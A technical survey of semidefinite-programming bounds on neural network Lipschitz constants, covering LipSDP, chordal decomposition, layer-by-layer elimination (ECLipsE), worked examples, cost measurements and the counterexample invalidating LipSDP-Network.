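# Scaling semidefinite and polynomial bounds on the Lipschitz constant to larger neural networks

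## What does the semidefinite program compute, and why does it become too large?

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network limits how far the output can move when the input moves. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here f is the function that the network computes, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm unless the text names another. If L is 3, an input change of length 0.1 shifts the output by at most 0.3.

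Guaranteeing a network's behaviour requires a proven upper bound on L, since anyone relying on a value below the true L would certify unsafe inputs as safe. Computing L exactly is generally intractable, because Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

In classification, if the winning class leads every other class by a score margin γ, a Lipschitz bound L guarantees that no input change shorter than γ/(√2·L) can alter the decision, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) show in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. A bound half as large therefore certifies twice the distance. In control engineering, L limits the gain of a network in a feedback loop, and Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) build stability tests on bounds of this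 kind in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*.

The bound that takes the least computation is a product of matrix norms. A feedforward network alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function φ, the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. The most common choice is the ReLU, φ(v) = max(0, v). The network has weight matrices W_1, …, W_l and constant shifts, or biases, b_1, …, b_l. Starting from z_0 = x, hidden layer i computes z_i = φ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), and the output is W_l z_{l−1} + b_l. The operator norm ‖W_i‖ is the largest factor by which W_i can stretch a vector. The ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs, so their Lipschitz constants are at most 1. The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan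 (2026) prove in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. So L is at most ‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖·…·‖W_l‖, which is called the product bound.

The product bound takes almost no computation, but it is often loose. It is exact only if the vector that each matrix stretches most passes through the activations without shrinking and then points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published cases in which the product bound is too large by a factor of 100 and others in which the factor exceeds 10^20.

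### From one neuron to a matrix condition

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces the multiplication with a semidefinite program (SDP). An SDP is a convex optimization problem that has a linear objective and requires a matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, to have no negative eigenvalues.

LipSDP uses only the slope restriction of the activation function φ, meaning that the slope of the line between any two points on its graph lies in a fixed interval. For the ReLU and tanh, that interval is [0,1]. The same interval is valid for the sigmoid but wider than necessary, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, as Luo and colleagues show. The derivation below uses [0,1].

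Take two inputs, run both through the network, and write Δ for the difference between the two runs at any point. Consider one neuron. Let s be the difference in what enters its activation function and t the difference in what comes out. Slope restriction puts t somewhere between 0 and s, so t and s − t never have opposite signs, and

t² − s·t ≤ 0.

This quadratic inequality holds for any two inputs. It implies both that |t| ≤ |s|, which is all that the product bound uses, and that a neuron's output never falls when its input rises.

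Now multiply the inequality by a number λ ≥ 0, the neuron's multiplier. The inequality stays true. Add up the weighted inequalities for all neurons of layer i and collect their multipliers in a diagonal matrix Λ_i. The biases cancel in a difference, so the vector that enters the activations of layer i is W_i Δz_{i−1}, and the sum reads

q_i = Δz_i^T Λ_i Δz_i − Δz_i^T Λ_i W_i Δz_{i−1} ≤ 0.

The aim is a number F > 0 with F‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖², where Δy is the output difference W_l Δz_{l−1}, because that would give L ≤ 1/√F. Suppose that the multipliers and F satisfy

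‖Δz_0‖² + q_1 + … + q_{l−1} − F ‖W_l Δz_{l−1}‖² ≥ 0

for all vectors Δz_0, …, Δz_{l−1}, including combinations that no pair of inputs could ever produce. For real pairs of inputs every q_i is zero or negative. Dropping those terms can only raise the left side, and what remains is ‖Δx‖² − F‖Δy‖² ≥ 0. That is the claim.

The left side of the long inequality is a quadratic form in the stacked vector (Δz_0, …, Δz_{l−1}). A quadratic form is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. With two hidden layers the matrix is

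```
[  I              −½ W_1^T Λ_1     0                   ]
[ −½ Λ_1 W_1       Λ_1            −½ W_2^T Λ_2         ]
[  0              −½ Λ_2 W_2       Λ_2 − F W_3^T W_3   ]
```

and each further hidden layer adds one more block row and column of the same kind. The matrix is block-tridiagonal: only neighbouring layers share a nonzero block. Its entries are linear in F and the multipliers, so maximizing F subject to this constraint is an SDP, and LipSDP returns 1/√F at the maximum.

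This layout follows *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024). Other papers flip the sign of the matrix or rescale the unknowns. The original version minimizes ρ = 1/F over matrices T, with Λ = 2T/ρ, and gives the same bounds.

Any nonnegative multipliers and F that together satisfy the constraint form a feasible point, and every feasible point gives a valid upper bound on L, even if it is not optimal. Feasible points are also easy to find. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for one that reproduces the product bound, so LipSDP at its optimum is never worse than the product bound.

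LipSDP has two valid versions. LipSDP-Neuron gives every hidden neuron its own multiplier, while LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, so that Λ_i = λ_i I. LipSDP-Layer is a special case of LipSDP-Neuron, so LipSDP-Neuron's bound is always at least as tight. The 2019 paper also proposed a third version with multipliers for pairs of neurons, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) refuted it with a counterexample.

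### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = φ(2x_1) + 2φ(x_2).

The first weight matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so its norm is 2. The second is the row (1, 2), with norm √5, so the product bound is 2√5, about 4.472. The gradient is (2, 2) where both neurons are active and shorter elsewhere, so the true constant is L = √8, about 2.828. The product bound is too large because the first matrix stretches x_1 most, while the second puts its larger weight on the other neuron.

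For LipSDP, let t_1 and t_2 be the output differences of the two neurons. The constraint requires that

Δx_1² − 2λ_1 Δx_1 t_1 + λ_1 t_1² + Δx_2² − λ_2 Δx_2 t_2 + λ_2 t_2² ≥ F (t_1 + 2t_2)²

for all values of the four differences. Completing the squares in Δx_1 and Δx_2, and choosing those two to make the squares vanish, leaves

(λ_1 − λ_1²) t_1² + (λ_2 − λ_2²/4) t_2² ≥ F (t_1 + 2t_2)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest F that works for all t_1 and t_2 satisfies

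1/F = 1/(λ_1 − λ_1²) + 4/(λ_2 − λ_2²/4).

LipSDP-Neuron can minimize the two terms separately. The first is smallest at λ_1 = ½ and the second at λ_2 = 2. Both terms then equal 4, so 1/F = 8 and the bound is √8, which is the true constant. LipSDP-Layer must use the same λ in both terms. The best value is near λ = 0.69, where 1/F is about 11.68 and the bound is about 3.418.

Papers usually divide a bound by the product bound of the same network so that results on different networks are comparable. This ratio is called the normalized bound, and a lower value means a tighter bound. Here it is 0.63 for LipSDP-Neuron and 0.76 for LipSDP-Layer.

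### Where the tightness comes from, and where it stops

The two versions give different bounds in this example because of how the weights are scaled. Since φ(2x_1) = 2φ(x_1) for a ReLU, f also equals 2φ(x_1) + 2φ(x_2). The first weight matrix is then the identity, the second is (2, 2), and even the product bound equals √8. Moving a positive factor from one side of a ReLU to the other changes the product bound but not the function. Kuang and colleagues point out that such rescaling does not affect LipSDP-Neuron, because its separate multipliers absorb the factors, but does affect LipSDP-Layer.

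They also measured how much of the gain from semidefinite programming comes from rescaling alone. For a 3-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, the product bound was 26.78. A search for the best rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a faster way of finding multipliers for LipSDP-Neuron, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone gave a little over half of that improvement. This is only one network, but the result suggests that the matrix constraint does not account for the whole gain.

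The remainder comes from the sign information in t² − s·t ≤ 0. A network with one input shows this in isolation:

g(x) = φ(x + b_1) − φ(x + b_2).

Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, and no rescaling lowers it. But when x moves, both neurons respond in the same direction, and the output takes their difference, so the two responses can never add. LipSDP accounts for this and gives a bound of 1. With both multipliers equal to 2 and F = 1, the constraint holds because its left side minus its right side is (Δx − t_1 − t_2)², which is never negative.

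The same example shows that LipSDP can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. If b_1 and b_2 differ, g has slope 1 or −1 between the two kinks, and the bound of 1 is exact. If b_1 = b_2, then g is zero everywhere and L = 0, but LipSDP still returns 1 because the first step of its derivation eliminates the biases. Its bound must therefore hold for every choice of biases with the given weights. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer of width d in which changing only the biases moves the true constant between 0 and a value of order d. They argue that such losses can compound from layer to layer in deep networks.

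No fast method can avoid some looseness of this sort. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) showed that even approximating the constant is hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) showed that for three-layer ReLU networks, approximating it within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard in the Euclidean norm and many other norms. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time bound is arbitrarily loose on some networks. Experiments are needed to measure how tight a bound is on networks that people actually train.

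### The cost of solving it

Suppose a network has n hidden layers of m neurons each. The LipSDP matrix then has about nm rows, plus one for each input coordinate, and LipSDP-Neuron has about nm unknowns. Interior-point solvers, the standard tool for SDPs, move through the interior of the feasible region towards the optimum and solve a large system of linear equations at every step. Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity as O(A³ + A²B²) for a matrix with A rows and B unknowns. With A and B both near nm, this is O(n⁴m⁴), so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies the estimate by 16.

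The computation grows steeply but polynomially, although Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, loosely describe LipSDP's computation as growing exponentially with the number of layers. The table shows their 2024 measurements on random ReLU networks with 80 neurons per layer, run on a 12-core laptop with 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit.

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron, seconds | LipSDP-Layer, seconds | LipSDP-Neuron, normalized bound | LipSDP-Layer, normalized bound |
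| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 17.8 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 303.4 | 125.1 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 30 | over limit | 393.5 | – | 0.86 |
| 50 | over limit | over limit | – | – |

Going from 10 to 20 layers multiplied the time of LipSDP-Neuron by about 7, well short of 16, because fixed overheads and steps that require less computation still take much of the time at these sizes. In the timings of Fazlyab and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer, time grew more steeply at larger widths. It grew roughly as the 2.4th power of the width from 500 to 1,000 neurons (5.2 to 27.9 seconds), and roughly as the 3.7th power from 2,500 to 3,000 neurons (376 to 735 seconds).

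Those one-layer timings also show why sharing multipliers saves less time than one might hope. With a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer has just two unknowns, λ and F, but at 3,000 neurons it still took 473 seconds because the matrix was as large as before and the solver had to factor it at every step. Sharing also loosens the bound, and can loosen it a lot in deep, narrow networks. For a random network with 50 layers of 20 neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani obtained a normalized bound of 0.38 from LipSDP-Neuron and 0.62 from LipSDP-Layer.

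Memory is the other limit. *An Optimal-Storage Approach to Semidefinite Programming using Approximate Complementarity* (2019) describes the bargain that interior-point solvers offer: few iterations, on the order of √A times the logarithm of the desired precision, and a great deal of work and storage in each. Such a solver keeps three kinds of object:

- dense A × A matrices, namely the current value of the constrained matrix and its counterpart in the dual problem;
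- a B × B matrix, the Schur complement matrix, which holds the linear equations for the next step;
- the problem data, meaning one coefficient matrix per unknown, which take up to A²B numbers if the software does not exploit zeros.

The middle item is usually the bottleneck in large problems. It is generally dense even when the original constraint is mostly zeros, because each entry involves the inverse of a matrix, and the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually dense. According to *RepLAB* (2019), a paper on software that shrinks SDPs by exploiting symmetry, factoring this matrix takes time of order B³ and accounts for most of the running time whenever B is much larger than A.

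Memory use also depends on how the software states the problem. If it turns every entry of the constrained matrix into a separate equation, B grows like A², and the B × B array grows like A⁴. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) reports an example from outside neural networks, filling in missing matrix entries. On this problem, a standard solver ran out of memory on a 16 GB workstation at about 800 rows. The paper's modified solver handled up to 5,024 rows, a size at which the B × B array alone would have needed 1,600 GB of storage.

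LipSDP reaches its limit at a similar order of magnitude. Wang and colleagues ran it with the commercial solver Mosek on a server with 528 GB of memory. An MNIST classifier with one hidden layer, whose constraint has 1,041 rows, took 55 seconds and 170 MB, and LipSDP gave a bound of 4.82, compared with 9.31 for the product bound. For a small convolutional network for the same digits, the constraint has 4,021 rows, and the solver ran out of memory. One dense array of that size takes only about 129 MB, so it is not obvious what used up 528 GB. One possible explanation is the problem data, since a full coefficient matrix for each of some 3,200 multipliers would take roughly 420 GB in total.

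Whether the solver runs out of time or memory first depends on the time limit. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the runs stopped at the 15-minute limit, while Wang and colleagues allowed ten hours and the solver ran out of memory first. A user can extend the time limit, but a solver that cannot store its matrices returns no bound. A matrix with 4,021 rows is also small compared with the 22,529 rows that Wang and colleagues count for a modest classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

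Most entries of the LipSDP matrix are zero, so it may be possible to split the constraint into small pieces without loosening the bound. Other ways to handle larger networks can loosen it. One is to use fewer multipliers, as LipSDP-Layer does. Another is to choose the multipliers for one part of the network at a time instead of optimizing over all layers jointly. Fazlyab and colleagues did a crude version of this in 2019, when they cut a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons into 5-layer pieces, bounded each piece with LipSDP-Neuron and multiplied the results, all in about 12 minutes. A third is to stop the solver before it reaches the optimum, which still gives a valid bound if it stops at a feasible point. A different family of bounds treats L as the maximum of a polynomial and replaces the maximization with a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum is at least as large. These relaxations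 form a hierarchy that grows larger and tighter with its order, so a bigger network can be handled by using a lower order.

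## Can the large matrix constraint be split without losing accuracy?

The large LipSDP constraint can be split into many small semidefinite constraints without changing the optimum, because the zeros in its matrix form a pattern called chordal sparsity. The small constraints overlap, though, and keeping them consistent takes memory.

### Chordal graphs and the decomposition theorem

A graph can record where a symmetric matrix may have nonzero entries. It has one vertex for each row, and an edge joins vertices i and j if entry (i, j) may be nonzero. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, meaning an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle.

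Suppose the graph of a symmetric matrix X is chordal and has the maximal cliques C_1, …, C_p. Write X ⪰ 0 if X has no negative eigenvalues. The decomposition theorem states that X ⪰ 0 exactly when

X = E_1^T X_1 E_1 + … + E_p^T X_p E_p with X_k ⪰ 0 for every k.

The block X_k has one row for each vertex of C_k. The matrix E_k^T X_k E_k is the same size as X, with the entries of X_k in the rows and columns of C_k and zeros elsewhere.

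If such blocks exist, then X ⪰ 0, because a sum of matrices without negative eigenvalues has none either. The theorem adds that a chordal X ⪰ 0 always has such blocks. A small example shows what finding them involves:

```
[ 1  1  0 ]
[ 1  c  1 ]
[ 0  1  1 ]
```

The maximal cliques are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Both contain vertex 2, so the two blocks must divide the entry c between them. If the first block gets a and the second gets c − a, each share must be at least 1, so a split exists exactly when c ≥ 2. The whole matrix has determinant c − 2, so it also has no negative eigenvalue exactly when c ≥ 2. Checking the two overlapping 2 × 2 submatrices separately is not enough, because when c = 1.5 neither has a negative eigenvalue but the whole matrix does.

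Without chordality the theorem can fail. One counterexample is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose graph is a four-vertex cycle with no chord. Its diagonal entries are 1.5, and the entries for neighbouring vertices are 1, except for one pair with −1. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 ± √2, all positive. The maximal cliques are the four edges, so a split would use four positive semidefinite 2 × 2 blocks, each with 1 or −1 off the diagonal. The diagonal entries of each block must sum to at least 2, which requires a total of at least 8. The diagonal of the matrix sums to 6, so no split exists.

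### Splitting LipSDP between layers

Each row of the block-tridiagonal LipSDP matrix corresponds to an input coordinate or a hidden neuron. The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) draws a layered network as a chain with one vertex per layer, whose maximal cliques are the pairs of consecutive layers.

The pattern needs a small adjustment at the level of single neurons. Two neurons in one layer and two in the next form a cycle of four, which has no chord if the entries between neurons of the same layer are zero, as they are in the diagonal matrix Λ_i. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a pattern that allows nonzero entries anywhere inside a layer's block. This loses no accuracy, since an entry that may be nonzero can still be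 zero. The graph is then chordal, and its maximal cliques are the pairs of consecutive layers.

For two hidden layers, the single LipSDP constraint becomes two:

```
[  I              −½ W_1^T Λ_1 ]
[ −½ Λ_1 W_1       X           ]  ⪰ 0

[  Λ_1 − X        −½ W_2^T Λ_2       ]
[ −½ Λ_2 W_2       Λ_2 − F W_3^T W_3 ]  ⪰ 0
```

The new unknown X is a symmetric matrix that splits Λ_1 between the two constraints, just as a and c − a split the entry c. Λ_1 is diagonal, but X is generally full because the first constraint requires X to be at least as large as ¼ Λ_1 W_1 W_1^T Λ_1, which couples all the neurons in the layer.

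Xue and colleagues call the resulting program Chordal-LipSDP, which maximizes F over the multipliers and all the divisions together. They prove that a choice of F and multipliers is feasible for LipSDP exactly when some division makes it feasible for Chordal-LipSDP. The two programs therefore have the same optimum, and with one multiplier per neuron, Chordal-LipSDP gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron.

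The largest network in their experiments has two inputs and 50 layers. The last layer is the linear output, which leaves 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. The sizes follow from the clique structure:

| | LipSDP-Neuron | Chordal-LipSDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semidefinite constraints | 1 | 49 |
| Rows in the largest constraint | 2,452 | 100 |
| Distinct entries in the constrained matrices | 3,007,378 | 243,778 |
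| Multipliers, plus F | 2,451 | 2,451 |

The constraint for the inputs and the first hidden layer has 52 rows, and the other 48 have 100 each. Factoring a matrix takes work proportional to the cube of its size, so factoring all 49 small matrices takes about 300 times less work than factoring the large one.

The number of constraints grows with the depth of the network, but their size depends only on the width. Splitting therefore doesn't help with a network that has one hidden layer, because the inputs and hidden neurons already form a single clique that covers the whole matrix. A network for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 input coordinates, so one of its constraints has more than 3,072 rows, however narrow the hidden layers are.

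### The equations that tie the blocks together

Chordal-LipSDP requires the blocks to add up to the LipSDP matrix, which gives one scalar equation for every position where that matrix may be nonzero. For the 50-layer network, there are 182,578 equations in 243,778 block entries, leaving 61,200 entries free once the multipliers are fixed. These come from the 48 overlaps between consecutive constraints, each of which has a symmetric 50 × 50 division matrix with 1,275 distinct entries.

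These equations take memory because they enlarge the solver's Schur complement matrix. In plain LipSDP, that matrix can have one row per unknown, so with 2,451 unknowns it takes about 48 MB. A dense matrix with one row for each of the 182,578 equations would take about 267 GB, more than twice the 125 GB of the machine that Xue and colleagues used. A good solver avoids storing most of the matrix, because equations from distant layers do not interact and their shared entries are zero. Even then, the remaining entries take roughly 9 GB, almost 200 times as much as plain LipSDP needs.

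In a network with n hidden layers of m neurons, each pair of consecutive layers adds about 2m² equations to Chordal-LipSDP, all of which interact. Solving them takes on the order of m⁶ operations per pair, or about n·m⁶ in total, compared with an estimated n⁴m⁴ for plain LipSDP. By this rough count, doubling the depth doubles the running time of Chordal-LipSDP but multiplies that of plain LipSDP by 16. Doubling the width multiplies the running time of Chordal-LipSDP by 64. Chordal-LipSDP should therefore save time on deep, narrow networks.

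Xue and colleagues found that plain LipSDP often ran ten times faster when they gave the solver the dual problem, an equivalent program with the roles of unknowns and constraints exchanged. This is likely because the original form can generate one equation for each of the roughly three million matrix entries, while the dual needs only about one per multiplier. Using the dual did not noticeably help Chordal-LipSDP, so any speed-up from splitting depends on which form of LipSDP it is compared with.

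### Measured running times

Xue and colleagues compared the two programs on 50 random networks, one for each combination of five widths from 10 to 50 and ten depths from 5 to 50. Every network had two inputs, two outputs and normally distributed weights. The researchers solved both programs with Mosek on a 28-core machine.

Chordal-LipSDP was clearly faster on networks deeper than about 20 layers. At depths of 10 or less it was not necessarily faster, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the overhead of creating many small constraints and the large set of equations between them. They plot the running times but do not state an overall speed-up factor. The product bound took less than 0.1 seconds on every network. They ran CP-Lip, an earlier method whose running time grows exponentially with depth, only up to depth 25.

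To address numerical precision, Xue and colleagues also rescaled the weights of larger networks, which made the solver work better. This is harmless for a ReLU network because, if f(x) = c_1 f̂(c_0 x) for known positive constants c_0 and c_1, multiplying a bound for the rescaled network f̂ by c_0 c_1 gives a bound for f.

The evidence is good within its scope, since the bounds are provably identical and the experiments only have to measure time and memory. But they cover only random networks with two inputs and at most 50 neurons per layer. The largest has 2,450 hidden neurons, so its LipSDP matrix is smaller than the 4,021-row matrix of the small convolutional digit classifier on which plain LipSDP ran out of memory. Image classifiers also have many more inputs and often wider layers, both of which enlarge the constraints that the split produces. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep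 Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP-based methods, including those that decompose the program, as much less scalable than the product bound.

The same sparsity also helps with safety verification, which checks whether a network's outputs stay within a safe set for every input in a given region. *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2021) found chordal sparsity in a semidefinite program for this problem and reported a significant speed-up with no loss of accuracy. The method handles only ReLU activations.

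### Coupled multipliers and a false inequality

A false inequality invalidates the experiments' apparent finding that Chordal-LipSDP could give much tighter bounds than LipSDP-Neuron with little extra computation.

Besides the inequality t² − s·t ≤ 0 for each neuron's input difference s and output difference t, the version with multipliers for pairs of neurons, which Fazlyab and colleagues called LipSDP-Network, includes one for each pair i and j:

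(t_i − t_j)² − (s_i − s_j)(t_i − t_j) ≤ 0.

Each of these has its own nonnegative multiplier. If the inequality were true, t_i − t_j would always lie between 0 and s_i − s_j, and including it could only tighten the bound.

Coupling every pair of neurons would destroy the matrix's sparsity. Xue and colleagues therefore numbered the neurons from the first layer to the last and coupled only those whose numbers differ by at most τ. Setting τ = 0 gives LipSDP-Neuron, and the largest possible τ gives LipSDP-Network. Each clique grows by up to τ rows. On the 50-layer network of width 50, τ = 8 raises the number of multipliers from 2,450 to 22,014. At τ = 8 and above, the machine sometimes terminated the process, most likely because it ran out of memory.

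The computed bound fell quickly as τ increased, by at least a factor of 10, but the inequality behind this improvement is false. A pair of ReLU neurons gives a counterexample. Suppose the inputs of both neurons rise by 1, and neuron i is active throughout while neuron j stays inactive. Then s_i = s_j = 1, t_i = 1 and t_j = 0. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1, but it would have to be at most 0 for the inequality to hold.

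*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* gives a similar example. One ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1, so the input differences are 1.5 and 1, and the output differences are 0 and 1. The quantity that should be nonnegative, −2 times the left side above, is −3. The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters.

The mistake comes from the proof in the 2019 paper. Fazlyab and colleagues first prove a correct statement about a single function φ with φ(0) = 0. The points (x_i, φ(x_i)) and (x_j, φ(x_j)) lie on the same graph, so slope restriction limits the slope between them. They then apply this statement to differences, replacing φ with the shifted function δ ↦ φ(x_i + δ) − φ(x_i). This function depends on x_i, the operating point of neuron i, so two neurons generally have different shifted functions. Their points then lie on different graphs,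 and slope restriction does not limit the slope between those points.

A false inequality in the derivation does not by itself prove that the final bound is wrong. The counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* settles that as well. It is a network with one input, two tanh neurons and one output, which simplifies to

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, this function stays within 0.0843 of the cosine. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, so L is about 0.93.

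Both neurons have the same input weight, so s_1 = s_2 = Δx for any two inputs. The pair inequality then reduces to (t_1 − t_2)² ≤ 0, which would force t_1 = t_2. But the output difference is exactly t_1 − t_2, so the inequality would mean that the output never changes. Written out with the pair's multiplier λ_12 and the other multipliers set to zero, the constraint is

Δx² + λ_12 (t_1 − t_2)² − F (t_1 − t_2)² ≥ 0.

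With λ_12 = F, it holds for every F, so the claimed bound 1/√F can be arbitrarily small even though the network's output changes with its input.

LipSDP-Neuron handles this network correctly. The network has the same form as the earlier example g(x) = φ(x + b_1) − φ(x + b_2), for which LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 1.

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues noted that the coupled bounds almost coincided with ‖W_l ⋯ W_1‖, the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they used as a lower bound on L. This closeness does not show that the coupled bounds were nearly exact, because ‖W_l ⋯ W_1‖ is the smallest value that the coupled program can return. If every activation passed its input through unchanged, then t_i would equal s_i for every neuron and all the inequalities would hold. The program's bound must therefore also hold for that linear network, whose Lipschitz constant is ‖W_l ⋯ W_1‖.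 In the counterexample, this norm and the program's bound are both 0, so a coupled bound close to ‖W_l ⋯ W_1‖ may lie below the true constant.

Xue and colleagues added a correction to a revised version of their paper, explaining that they learned of the counterexample after publication and that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. Their analysis of the sparsity pattern still holds for every τ, as does the equivalence between the large constraint and the small ones. But the tighter bounds at τ > 0 do not count as upper bounds, and the running times at those settings are for a program that does not certify the constant in general.

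The published conference version does not contain this correction. In November 2025, the code page of Fazlyab and colleagues still listed LipSDP-Network as the most accurate option, without a warning. A user may not notice the problem from the output, because LipSDP-Network and LipSDP-Neuron both return 36.482 on the page's example network.

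## Can the program be solved one layer at a time?

The program can almost be solved one layer at a time. LipSDP's large condition splits into one small test per layer without loosening the bound. Choosing one layer's multipliers before the next layer's generally does loosen it, though usually only slightly in the published tests.

### Cutting the network into pieces

A cruder way to shrink the problem is to split the network into pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP, and multiply the results, as Fazlyab and colleagues did for their 500-layer network. The pieces share no weights, so several processors can work on them in parallel. The running time grew slightly more slowly than the depth, from 87 seconds for a 50-layer network to about 12 minutes for the 500-layer network of the same width.

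Cutting the network after every layer gives the product bound, and leaving it whole gives LipSDP. A single cut can loosen the result even when the bound on each piece is exact. This happens when the earlier example, f(x) = φ(2x_1) + 2φ(x_2), is cut after the hidden layer. The first piece maps (x_1, x_2) to (φ(2x_1), φ(x_2)) and has Lipschitz constant 2. The second piece multiplies by the row (1, 2) and has constant √5. Their product is 2√5, whereas LipSDP-Neuron gives the true constant, √8.

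Multiplying the pieces' constants discards the direction of the change. An input change of length 1 can change the first neuron's output by up to 2 but the second neuron's by at most 1, and the two output differences always lie in the ellipse ¼t_1² + t_2² ≤ 1. The constant 2 implies only that t_1² + t_2² ≤ 4. The second piece puts its larger weight on the second neuron, so its worst case under this looser bound is a difference that the first piece cannot produce. Passing the whole ellipse to the next piece, instead of one number, would avoid this loss.

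### Eliminating one layer at a time

ECLipsE, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, passes on such an ellipse in the form of a matrix. It relies on a standard fact about block matrices. If A is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, then

```
[ A   B^T ]
[ B   C   ]
```

has only positive eigenvalues exactly when C − B A^{-1} B^T does. This smaller matrix is the Schur complement. It comes from completing the square in the variables that belong to A and then choosing those variables to make the square vanish.

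In the LipSDP matrix for two hidden layers, the first block is I and the block below it is −½ Λ_1 W_1. Eliminating the input difference Δz_0 leaves

```
[  M_1            −½ W_2^T Λ_2       ]
[ −½ Λ_2 W_2       Λ_2 − F W_3^T W_3 ]
```

with M_1 = Λ_1 − ¼ Λ_1 W_1 W_1^T Λ_1. The other blocks stay the same because the input shares a nonzero block only with the first hidden layer. Eliminating Δz_1 in the same way leaves a single block, M_2 − F W_3^T W_3. For any depth, the pattern is

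M_0 = I,
G_i = W_i M_{i−1}^{-1} W_i^T,
M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i G_i Λ_i.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the full LipSDP matrix has only positive eigenvalues exactly when M_1, …, M_{l−2} and M_{l−1} − F W_l^T W_l all do. Each of these matrices has one row per neuron in a single layer. LipSDP also allows zero eigenvalues, but excluding them does not change the best bound because the remaining feasible points come arbitrarily close to the optimum. For fixed multipliers, the best value of 1/F is ‖G_l‖, so the bound on L is √‖G_l‖.

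Kuang and colleagues explain the recursion as a chain of distance measures. For any two inputs,

Δz_i^T M_i Δz_i ≤ Δz_{i−1}^T M_{i−1} Δz_{i−1}.

The size of the difference, measured at each layer with that layer's matrix, therefore never grows from one layer to the next. Since M_0 = I, every difference that an input change of length 1 can cause at layer i lies in the ellipsoid v^T M_i v ≤ 1. Xu and Sivaranjani call M_i the messenger matrix because it carries this information forward.

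In the example, the best multipliers are ½ and 2. They make M_1 diagonal with entries ¼ and 1, which describes the ellipse found above, and they give G_2 = 4 + 4 = 8. Cutting the network amounts to replacing M_1 with the smaller matrix ¼I, so G_2 becomes 4 + 16 = 20 and the bound is 2√5 again. For any cut after a hidden layer, the recursion on the uncut network is at least as tight when it uses the same multipliers, suitably rescaled.

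The recursion also simplifies the chordal splitting of Xue and colleagues, in which an unknown matrix X divides Λ_1 between two neighbouring constraints. Elimination sets X to ¼ Λ_1 G_1 Λ_1, the smallest value that the first constraint allows, and leaves M_1 = Λ_1 − X for the second. This removes the division matrices and the equations linking them. But M_i then depends nonlinearly on the multipliers of all layers up to i, so the small tests no longer form an SDP if all multipliers are unknown at once.

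### Choosing the multipliers in order

ECLipsE avoids this difficulty by fixing the multipliers in order, from the first layer to the last. When it reaches layer i, M_{i−1} and G_i are already known, and it chooses Λ_i to make ‖G_{i+1}‖ as small as possible. The final bound is √‖G_l‖. A uniformly smaller G_i leaves more choices of Λ_i that pass the test and makes G_{i+1} smaller for each of them.

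The norm ‖G_{i+1}‖ is at most 1/c exactly when M_i − c W_{i+1}^T W_{i+1} has no negative eigenvalues. The task is therefore to find the largest c that some Λ_i allows. M_i is quadratic in Λ_i, but using the Schur complement in reverse makes the constraint linear. The small SDP maximizes c > 0 over nonnegative diagonal matrices Λ_i, subject to the condition that

```
[ Λ_i − c W_{i+1}^T W_{i+1}    ½ Λ_i G_i^{1/2} ]
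[ ½ G_i^{1/2} Λ_i              I               ]
```

has only positive eigenvalues. Here G_i^{1/2} is the symmetric square root of G_i. For a layer of m neurons, the matrix has 2m rows and the program has m + 1 unknowns. Unlike with chordal splitting, the number of network inputs does not matter, because G_1 = W_1 W_1^T has one row per neuron however many columns W_1 has.

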